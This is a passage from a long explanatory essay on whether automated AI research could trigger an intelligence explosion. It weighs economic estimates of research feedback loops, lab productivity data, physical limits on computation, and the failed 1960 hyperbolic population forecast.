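If the last condition held, a fixed number of human researchers would be enough to produce an explosion without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu call this "fairly implausible".

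One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor uses 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing got much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies responded by buying a lot more computing per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. The estimate is 2.58, well within the range where an explosion is possible.

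But the AI models that companies were trying to improve also grew, so an experiment on a leading model needed far more computing in 2024 than in 2014. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, using as the input the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

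The two elasticities differ because they rest on different definitions of an input, and the data cannot show which definition is right. Sampling error does not explain the gap. If each estimate is moved two standard errors toward the other, using the larger of the published errors, the first elasticity is still above 1 and the second is still below it.

The data are also poor. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both co-wrote, cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs, a ratio 27 times as high as the one they had assumed. A constant error would not affect the estimated elasticities, but a ratio that changed over the years would.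 The second elasticity estimate is especially vulnerable because it treats the number of large experiments as constant.

Small experiments may offer a way around the bottleneck. If researchers can predict how a method will perform from a run a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage like this leaves the condition for an explosion unchanged. But if AI researchers make better predictions as they become more capable, the number of useful experiments grows along with the AI workforce. If the two grow in proportion, the bottleneck disappears from the equations and the first row of the table applies again. Much therefore depends on how far experiments can shrink and still be informative, which is unknown.

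Gains in training efficiency may depend on the size of the model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who estimated that the efficiency of the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. The paper's appendix gives an extreme example in which capability equals the amount of computing used for training, multiplied by either that same amount or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of computing, better algorithms can raise capability to 10,000, but further improvements to them add nothing without more chips.

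This pattern could also result from what researchers chose to work on. They expected to have more computing power every year, so they had little reason to look for methods that work best on a small scale. Nobody knows how many such methods they would have found if chips had been scarce.

In a later paper, Whitfill and Wu call the attempt to measure substitution inconclusive and propose experiments inside AI companies, which could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing. A cheaper version would ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Their answers would be informative about a doubling but less so about a millionfold increase, for reasons shown in the earlier table.

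### Chips, software and the rest of the economy

A bottleneck in computing power is permanent only if the supply is fixed. Better AI can help design chips, and companies that earn money from AI can buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects in one model of an economy in which progress in each technology can speed up research in the others.

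Two technologies that would each slow down alone can accelerate together. Suppose that improving software by 1% speeds up further progress in software by 0.9% and in hardware by 0.2%, and that improving hardware by 1% speeds up further progress in hardware by 0.9% and in software by 0.2%. Each has a feedback exponent of 0.9 if the other does not improve, so neither could sustain even exponential growth alone. When both improve at the same pace, the effects add up to an exponent of 1.1, and growth becomes infinite in a finite time. For any number of technologies, Davidson and colleagues arrange these effects in a matrix and test whether its largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1.

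Their model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, they automate all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough. This agrees with the model of Aghion and his co-authors, in which growth accelerates only if machines take over a larger percentage of people's remaining tasks each year.

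Like other smooth models, this one has no minimum generation time, so the simulation supports the claim that the loops reinforce one another more strongly than it supports the date.

In a piece on what happens once AI research is automated, Forethought judges the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration without the others to be roughly 50% for software, the fastest loop, 65% for chip technology, and 80% for chip production, the slowest. If these judgements are right, the slower loops are more likely to sustain acceleration alone.

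Chip production is a promising source of faster growth because machines that can make more machines do not depend on a stream of new ideas. In their review of the economics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate, whereas automating research would speed up that change but might not be enough to cause it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) explains that standard growth models predict super-exponential growth once AI can replace human labour, because society can then produce more labour by reinvesting its output. But land, energy and capital may be hard to accumulate quickly.

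So far, the economic loop depends mainly on investors' expectations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but that outside investment still pays for much of their spending. It also cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Permission to build can also be scarce. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

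### A faster pace and a rising pace

AI can make research much faster without starting an explosion. Suppose that research effort and the efficiency of AI software both triple every year, which corresponds to research returns of 1. AI then gives every researcher a one-time, lasting fourfold increase in productivity. Progress speeds up at first, but researchers also get through the easier improvements sooner, so in Jones's equation growth eventually falls back to tripling every year. In the long run, software is four times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, which is a lead of about 15 months at the old pace.

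The growth rate can keep rising only if each new system speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) builds this condition into its definition of recursive self-improvement. A system achieves a *recursive gain* if it helps produce a successor that can make the next comparable improvement with less work, and self-improvement counts as recursive only if such gains continue along a sequence of systems.

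*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves algorithms to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. The robot quickly picks the low-hanging fruit, but this saves work only once unless later robots can reach higher branches.

METR tried to measure how much AI agents can contribute to a project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that the volunteers had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and that METR estimated each further 1% would take roughly 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already found most of the easy improvements, but a self-improving system would soon face the same difficulty.

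AI may also speed up only part of the work. If training a model involves two necessary steps of equal cost, and AI makes one of them free, the total cost halves and then stops falling. Some steps also have little room for improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of low-level code that already uses chips at 50% of their potential, so it can improve at most twofold. It calls the result a "growth spurt", an acceleration that sustains itself for a while and is then limited by whatever AI has not improved.

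### How strong the loop is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, examines whether AI has already reached what it calls *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which the growth rate keeps rising as AI gets better, even if the number of researchers and the stock of chips stay the same. The paper measures AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index.

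Their calculation follows one trip round the loop:

1. Doubling the efficiency of AI software raises the index by about 4.5 points, judging by how much extra computing raises it.
2. Those 4.5 points make AI research more productive by some unknown amount.
3. More research effort improves efficiency. Both have recently grown about threefold a year, so doubling the effort eventually doubles the efficiency.

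The loop sustains itself if the 4.5 points at least double research effort, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

For the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues had to rely on a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. The researchers compare this with February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit. The index rose 16 points in between, which implies a productivity gain of 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They consider even 9% very likely too high, because people tend to overrate such gains and human work is only one of the inputs to research.

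The other measurements from the AI companies are self-reported too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, reports that engineers each added roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites Anthropic's figure that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the release of its coding agent. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since an agent may write ten lines where one would do. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. The 2025 Claude models did better half the time, and a model tested in April 2026 did better 64% of the time. This comparison is more relevant to the self-improvement loop, but it does not measure how much faster the next model arrives.

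The answer "not yet" depends on a few uncertain numbers. The next table repeats the calculation with other figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, and one estimate is that the efficiency of all AI software grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Research inputs triple every year in both columns. A loop above 1 sustains itself.

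| Productivity gain over 16 index points | Loop strength if efficiency grows threefold a year | If it grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Twofold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Five of the six combinations agree with the published conclusion. The exception combines the highest estimate of efficiency growth with a productivity figure that the paper describes as unreliable. But if researchers and chips kept increasing at a steady pace, even a loop of 0.56 would raise the rate of progress to about 2.3 times what it would be without feedback, and it would stay at that level.

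A greater weakness is that 9% is an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight, the rate over those eight would be 17% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the returns have probably been rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The average may therefore understate how strong the loop is now.

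Their equations offer a second way to estimate the loop, based on how much companies spend on running AI researchers. Older studies suggest that one index point is worth 15% to 30% more copies of the same AI. For the loop to sustain itself, AI labour would have to account for about half of all research spending if the figure is 30%, and all of it if the figure is 15%. The actual share is unknown but probably still small.

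OpenAI's use of coding agents is growing quickly, however. The company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on these agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, which would come to $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. He guesses that the sharp rise from late July began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

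Spending shows that OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful, but not that research has become proportionally faster. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Agents could be useful while these results stay flat if they mostly take over routine programming and leave the difficult parts of research to people. As in the 100-day project, further gains would shrink as the routine work approached zero.

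In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors list shortages of data, of computing power for training and experiments, and of abilities outside programming as reasons an acceleration might not last. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

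## Physical limits on computation and growth

Even if ideas, experiments and money never ran short, computers would still need energy, give off heat and be unable to send signals faster than light. These limits are far above today's technology, so we can infer little from them about the next decade. They matter for the stronger claim that capability could pass every finite level.

Some physical limits cap a *level*, such as a computer's speed or memory, and growth ends when the level reaches the cap. Others cap the *rate* at which the level rises, which can allow growth to continue forever. In Yudkowsky's halving series, the level is the computers' speed, even though it is measured in operations per second, and the rate is how fast that speed increases.

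| Limit | Formula | Example | What it caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | time ≥ distance/*c* | 0.33 billionths of a second to cross 10 cm | rate: how short a round can be |
| Landauer's principle | heat ≥ *kT* ln 2 per bit erased | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature | level: erasures per second on a given power supply |
| Margolus–Levitin bound | time ≥ *h*/4*E* per operation | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second for 1 kg | level: speed |
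| Bekenstein bound | bits ≤ 2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2) | 1.6 × 10⁴² bits for 1 kg in a one-litre sphere | level: memory |
| Waste heat | radiated heat ∝ *T*⁴ | 48°C of warming if the Earth's heat doubled | level: power used on a planet |
| Expansion into space | volume ≤ 4π(*ct*)³/3 | growth below 1% a year after 300 years | rate: growth of matter and energy |

Here *c* is the speed of light, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is absolute temperature, *h* is Planck's constant and *ħ* is *h*/2π. *E* is energy, *R* is the radius of a sphere enclosing the system, and *t* is the time since expansion began.

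### Signal speed

Light travels 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, and nothing carries information faster. A round of improvement that requires a signal to cross a ten-centimetre computer takes at least a third of a billionth of a second, and one that requires a signal to travel halfway around the Earth takes at least 0.067 seconds. The generation time therefore has a minimum, which by Ord's theorem rules out a blow-up.

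Moving a large memory through a narrow channel is slow. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, considers a computer that stores 10²³ bits on individual atoms. Reading them one after another at 10¹² bits a second would take over 3,000 years, and Lloyd estimates that reading and rewriting the whole memory would take about 10,000 years. Such a machine would need an enormous number of parallel channels to copy its contents to a successor quickly.

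### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information necessarily produces heat. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. But the basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so the difference must pass into the random motion of the surroundings as heat. The minimum heat per bit is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature of the surroundings.

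Actual computers use far more energy per operation than Landauer's minimum. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, put the figure at a billion times the minimum. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that a modern transistor uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, or about 35,000 times the minimum. Whole computers also spend energy on memory and on moving data, which may explain much of the difference between the two figures. Energy per operation could halve about 30 more times before reaching the minimum according to the first figure, or about 15 according to the second.

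Reilly and Lloyd estimate that the world's electronic computers together perform about 10²¹ operations a second. If each operation erased one bit with the minimum energy required, the computers would together use about three watts.

Landauer's minimum applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate, for example, turns two input bits into one output bit, so the inputs usually cannot be recovered from the output. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed that computers could do any calculation with reversible operations, which preserve enough information to run backwards. In principle, reversible operations need not produce any heat.

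A computer that otherwise avoids erasing information still has to use energy to correct errors, because correcting an error means erasing the information about what went wrong. Reilly and Lloyd point out that the total energy needed grows in proportion to the length of the computation, however rare the errors are. Making errors rarer lowers the energy needed per operation, so Landauer's principle does not set a fixed number of operations per joule. Refrigerating the computer doesn't avoid this energy use on a warm planet, because the refrigerator has to release the heat into warm surroundings.

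### How fast a kilogram can compute

To perform an operation, a computer has to move to a state that an ideal measurement could tell apart from the first. In quantum mechanics, a changing state is a combination of energy levels, each oscillating at a frequency proportional to its energy. The state becomes fully distinguishable from its starting point only once these oscillations have drifted far enough out of step. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that this takes a time of at least *h*/4*E*, where *h* is Planck's constant and *E* is the average energy above the lowest possible level.

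A system with one joule of energy can flip between two states at most 6 × 10³³ times a second. If it runs through a long sequence of different states, the limit is half that, or 3 × 10³³ changes a second.

Lloyd applied the faster figure to a one-kilogram computer he called the "ultimate laptop". By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Parallel processing doesn't raise the total, because dividing the energy among more components slows each of them down.

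To reach this speed, the computer would have to turn all its matter into usable energy. Lloyd compares the contents of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. It could tolerate only about one error in ten billion operations, and even then it would have to get rid of 4 × 10²⁶ watts of heat, slightly more than the Sun gives off. Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter, which contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored one bit and flipped 10¹⁵ times a second, the computer would perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second without having to turn its matter into energy, although cooling and controlling it would still be very difficult.

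Physicists still treat the Margolus-Levitin theorem as fundamental, and *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies exactly which systems reach the speed limit it sets. A system noisy enough to have some chance of being in any of its possible states never quite reaches that limit.

It is less clear that the theorem limits computing speed. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum computer whose state is spread over many steps of a calculation. The computer passes through only about three fully distinct states, however many steps the calculation has, so the calculation takes about as long as flipping a single bit. The number of operations per second for a given energy therefore has no upper bound.

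In Jordan's basic design, the hardware grows with the length of the calculation, and nobody knows whether such a machine could withstand noise. He argued that a speed limit needs further assumptions, such as a maximum density of information and a maximum signal speed, not that computers could be infinitely fast. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, makes the same point. Our universe appears to have both maximums, but Lloyd's number then depends on how the machine works, not on energy alone.

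Gravity may make the limit tighter. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, by Rodolfo Gambini, Rafael Porto and Jorge Pullin, uses ideas from quantum gravity to derive a bound for the ultimate laptop that is a thousand times lower than Lloyd's for parallel computation and a billion times lower for serial computation. That would remove about 10 of the doublings Lloyd's figure allows in the parallel case and about 30 in the serial case. These numbers are more speculative than Lloyd's because there is no established theory of quantum gravity.

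### How much a kilogram can store

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed that the information in a region cannot exceed a fixed multiple of its radius times its energy. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the maximum is 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd estimated that a computer of this mass and volume could store far less, about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Storing one bit per nucleus in ordinary matter would give 10²⁵ bits.

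Adding mass to the sphere raises the limit until the contents collapse into a black hole. The maximum is then proportional to surface area, and Jordan puts it at roughly 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre. A one-litre sphere could hold about 5 × 10⁶⁷ bits, but it would be a black hole weighing as much as seven Earths.

Bekenstein's bound strengthens Kurzweil's objection about "infinite information processing, from a finite world". A region of limited size and energy can hold only a limited number of bits, so the knowledge recorded there cannot grow forever.

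### Waste heat on a planet

The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount into space. Nearly all the energy that computers use becomes heat. If this heat adds to what the Earth absorbs from the sun, the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat away.

Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, adding heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight would warm the Earth by about 0.6°C, before counting effects such as melting ice. Doubling the total heat would warm it by about 48°C. People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts in total. If that doubled every two years, it would equal 1% of absorbed sunlight in 12 years and 100% in 25. Using sunlight that the planet would have absorbed anyway avoids most of the extra heat, but the supply of sunlight is also limited.

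More efficient computers could go much further. If erasing a bit took only the minimum energy set by Landauer's principle, 1% of absorbed sunlight would be enough to erase 4 × 10³⁵ bits a second. With that power, the world's present computing could double about 49 times if each operation erased one bit, or about 39 times if each erased a thousand. Reversible computers could exceed both figures.

### Expansion into space

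Computers in space don't heat the Earth, so they could use far more energy than computers on the ground. The Sun's whole output is about 38 doublings above 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Ord calls growth past the solar system "slow and cubic", because everything within reach after *t* years lies in a sphere with a radius of at most *t* light years.

The volume of that sphere doubles each time *t* rises by 26%, so each doubling takes longer than the last. After a thousand years, the next doubling takes 260 years. Annual growth falls below 1% after 300 years and below 0.1% after 3,000.

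Even today's modest rates of economic growth would soon exceed this limit if energy use had to grow as fast. Suppose a civilisation already used all the Sun's power and increased its energy use by 2% a year. After 1,300 years, it would need the output of 200 billion Suns, roughly one for every star in the galaxy, but its fastest ships would have covered only a small part of the galaxy. Stars are also unevenly spread. The accelerating expansion of the universe puts most distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the total energy within reach is finite.

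None of this could contribute to the halving series, because the series ends after four years and light takes 4.2 years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun.

### The halving series meets the limits

Suppose the series begins with a one-kilogram computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the lower end of Hutter's range for the human brain. The first doubling takes two years.

| Doublings completed | Operations per second | Limit |
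|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10²⁴ | The next doubling takes 0.06 seconds, less than light needs to go halfway round the Earth. |
| 60 | 10³³ | The next takes less than 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, in which light travels three centimetres. |
| 69 | 6 × 10³⁵ | Erasing one bit per operation produces more heat than 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. |
| 83 | 10⁴⁰ | The computer reaches Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter. |
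| 119 | 7 × 10⁵⁰ | The computer has just passed Lloyd's figure for matter turned entirely into energy, 5.4 × 10⁵⁰. |
| 170 | 10⁶⁶ | The next takes less than the Planck time, 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, where known physics no longer applies. |

The series of doublings cannot continue forever under known physics. By the sixtieth doubling, a signal could not cross a computer of ordinary size before the next doubling was over. A smaller computer would only postpone the problem, because after 88 doublings the next would end before light could cross an atom.

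The limit on signal speed rules out an infinite rate of progress but barely slows growth before then. If each round takes at least as long as light needs to cross ten centimetres, doublings stop getting shorter after the 58th, and the remaining 61 before Lloyd's limit take 20 billionths of a second in total. If each round requires a signal to travel halfway round the Earth, the series reaches Lloyd's limit about six seconds after the original blow-up date.

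Manufacturing time matters far more. If each round doubles the computer's speed but takes at least a week, the computer reaches Lloyd's limit after about six years. If the minimum is three months, it takes about 32 years. Even without acceleration, doubling every two years would reach the limit in 238 years, so ordinary exponential growth in speed cannot last either.

The limits also leave room for a vast increase. Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter allows 83 doublings of speed, and 30 are enough to make a computer a billion times as fast. Hutter thinks physics will probably prevent a singularity in the strict sense. But he argues that today's computers are so far from the limits that turning the planet into the best possible computers would still approximate a singularity reasonably well.

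The limit is finite however much matter the computer uses. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd extended the calculation to the whole universe. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) gives his result as at most 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits in the history of the universe. A count that started at one operation would pass 10¹²⁰ after 399 doublings.

Technology may never get near these figures. Ord lists several lower ceilings, including the best silicon chips can do, the best neural networks can do with a given amount of computing, and gaps in the available training data. An explosion could also stall because of a weakness in the AI that started it.

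He adds that intelligence may have limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game stacked against it, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. More operations per second would not remove these difficulties.

Software efficiency has a ceiling on any fixed task. A calculation that takes 10¹⁵ operations can become at most 10¹⁵ times as efficient, about 50 doublings, because it must use at least one operation. Measured efficiency might continue to rise if researchers keep choosing harder tasks, but we can't calculate by how much from the physical limits on hardware.

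### Tipler's collapsing universe

Some physical theories allow infinitely many operations in a finite time if we ignore the rest of physics. Davies's shrinking machines, for example, require matter to be continuous. Other proposals rely on features of the universe as a whole.

Frank Tipler set out his Omega Point theory most fully in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). The theory assumes that the universe will eventually stop expanding and collapse. If it collapses faster in some directions than in others, the resulting temperature differences could power computers, and the available energy would grow without limit as the end approached. Bekenstein's bound depends on radius times energy, so if energy rose faster than the radius fell, the information a shrinking universe could hold would also grow without limit, and infinitely many thoughts could fit into its last moments.

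Current evidence is against the first assumption, that the universe will eventually collapse. In 1998, two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Results from the DESI galaxy survey since 2024 have hinted that the acceleration may be weakening, but they fall far short of showing that the universe will collapse. Life would also have to control the collapse and keep computing at densities where no tested theory applies. Before reaching those densities, it could complete only finitely many operations.

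### Watching an eternity from inside a black hole

General relativity allows two travellers to age by very different amounts before they meet or exchange signals. In a *Malament–Hogarth spacetime*, named after David Malament and Mark Hogarth, the difference is infinite. A computer can run forever along one path, while an observer on another path takes only a finite time to reach a point where they can receive signals from the computer's entire history.

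In 2002, Gábor Etesi and István Németi proposed using an ideal rotating black hole to answer questions that no ordinary computer can settle. Under the equations for such a black hole, a computer outside could run forever, while an observer falling in would reach, in a finite time by their own clock, a point by which any signal from the computer would have arrived. The computer could search for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and send a signal if it found one. An observer who had received no signal by that point would know that no counterexample exists.

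The computer in this scenario would run at an ordinary speed by its own clock, but for an infinite time, so it would need endless energy and, for many problems, endless memory.

Few physicists expect real black holes to work this way. Light falling in from outside would gain energy as the observer approached the crucial point, without limit in the ideal case, and would probably destroy the observer or change the black hole's interior. The strong cosmic censorship conjecture holds that physics generally prevents spacetimes of this kind from forming, though its status depends on its exact formulation. Black holes should also slowly evaporate, so this one would not last forever. The equations of general relativity permit the scheme in an ideal case, but no one knows how to carry it out.

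### Dyson's endless thinking

In *Time without end* (1979), Freeman Dyson assumed that the universe would expand and cool forever, and asked whether a civilisation with a finite supply of energy could have infinitely many thoughts. He argued that it could, by thinking ever more slowly at ever lower temperatures and hibernating for long periods to get rid of heat.

In Dyson's scheme, a thought uses less energy at a lower temperature, so infinitely many thoughts can use a finite amount of energy. If each thought used half as much energy as the one before, all of them together would use twice as much as the first. This is the halving series with energy in place of time. The thoughts take forever and their rate falls towards zero, so the scheme allows unlimited total progress but not an infinite rate of progress.

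Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman replied in *Life, the Universe, and Nothing* (2000) that a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy in a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating. The temperature in such a universe never falls below a tiny minimum, because the expansion produces faint background radiation. Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit therefore stops falling, and the civilisation can erase only finitely many bits. They also argued that hibernation would fail even without acceleration, because an alarm clock needs energy and a finite quantum system cannot keep cooling in ever smaller steps.

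Dyson answered that life based on analogue rather than digital processes might still continue forever if the universe's expansion did not keep accelerating. That part of the dispute depends on what kinds of system could think. But the expansion of our universe appears to be accelerating, and this objection is much harder to avoid. If the acceleration stays constant, the minimum temperature is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, and the energy in one kilogram of matter would be enough for roughly 4 × 10⁶⁹ erasures.

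## Hyperbolic growth in historical data

In 1960, three engineers at the University of Illinois calculated that the number of people on Earth would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive. Population had followed the predicted curve closely for a long time, which shows that a real quantity can grow hyperbolically for centuries and then stop growing that way.

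### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply quickly at first, then compete for food, and their numbers level off. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) proposed that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions. A larger human population might protect itself better against nature, so its growth rate would rise with its size.

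To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the curve

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where *t* is the year. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Because the exponent is so close to 1, doubling the population roughly doubles its growth rate. This gives a feedback exponent of about 2, as in Yudkowsky's halving series.

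The statistical error on the date was five and a half years. The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was Heinz von Foerster's birthday, but the paper made a serious argument for trusting the extrapolation. By its calculations, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, each using the evidence available at the time. The 1960 forecast extended only 4% beyond the period the data covered.

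That 4% is misleading because it measures calendar time. On the fitted curve, population doubled fewer than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, but would have to double infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years.

The historian Alan MacEachern has used von Foerster's archive to ask whether the paper was a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, he reports that von Foerster had trained as a magician, and that an early draft had humanity "choke" to death before von Foerster and his co-authors settled on "squeezed". The prediction would hold only if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, and the paper called for a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat for population, to prevent this. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the date and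 expected some such limit on growth to take hold.

### How the curve failed

The next table compares the formula's figures with the actual population. Most of the actual figures come from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). The formula's figures are for the middle of the year, except in the last row.

| Date | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
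|---|---|---|
| about 1800 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |
| 13 October 2026 | about 2,000 | 8.3 |

For three decades after the forecast, there were more people than the formula predicted. The economist Javier Birchenall reviewed the forecast for *Science* in 2026. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), he found that the hyperbola did better than the conventional projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low. Population began to fall below the formula's predictions around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

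The actual growth rate fell below the formula's much earlier. The formula's growth rate is about 1 divided by the number of years left until it reaches infinity, which is 1.5% in 1960, 1.9% in 1974, 3.8% in 2000 and 29% in the middle of 2023. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and is now a little under 1%. Population was 12% above the formula's figure in 1974 but only 6% above it in 1987, so it must already have been growing more slowly than the formula required. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

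Writers disagree about when hyperbolic growth ended, partly because some look at the level and others at the growth rate. Kendiukhov puts the change at about 1970. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) plots the inverse of the growth rate against time, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that reaches zero on the blow-up date. It finds that the line held for about 290 years of the industrial era and that the trend reversed roughly six decades ago. The growth rate is the better first check of whether a hyperbola still holds, because the level can look hyperbolic for decades after the growth rate has stopped rising.

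On the predicted day, UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) described the failed model as exponential, but it was hyperbolic. An exponential model that kept the growth rate the formula gave for 1960 would have made a fairly good forecast of 7.5 billion people by November 2026. That would have been partly luck, since the real growth rate was first higher than this rate and then lower.

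#### Why growth slowed

Population grew so fast mainly because fewer children died, not because women had more of them. The economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that better nutrition, sanitation and knowledge of germs had kept more children alive. Once nearly all children survive, child mortality can hardly fall further.

People then had fewer children. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, points to surveys in which people almost everywhere say they want about two. He says in *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, a report in the Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung, that humanity evidently had a "peoplo-stat" built in. Von Foerster and colleagues had calculated that keeping the population constant would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The birth rate is now slightly below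 half that level, but the population is still growing because death rates have fallen too.

Even if parents had wanted more children, the curve could not have continued for long. Ediev notes that human fertility has a biological limit. The fastest-growing communities on record have grown by about 4% a year, and the growth rate predicted by the formula passed that level in 2002. Children also take many years to become parents, so by Ord's theorem population could never have become infinite at a finite date. Actual growth slowed long before it reached the biological limit, for reasons that the equation left out.

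### More people, more ideas

Ediev thinks the formula may have fit the data for so long because of a real feedback loop, in which larger populations produce more knowledge, and knowledge helps more people survive. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer turned this idea into a model of nearly all human history.

Kremer made two main assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, was that when technology improves, population grows until income per person is back at subsistence level. The second was that every person has the same chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Doubling the population then doubles the percentage rate at which technology improves.

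Sandberg gives a version of the equations. Let *A* be technology, *L* the population and *Y* total output:

Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α)

dA/dt = BLA

The exponent 1 − α is below 1 because land is fixed, so each additional worker adds less than the one before. If *Y/L* has to stay at subsistence level, *L* must be proportional to A^((1−α)/α). With α = 1/3, for example, doubling technology allows four times as many people to live on the same land. The growth rate of population is therefore (1 − α)/α times that of technology, which gives

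dL/dt = [B(1 − α)/α] · L²

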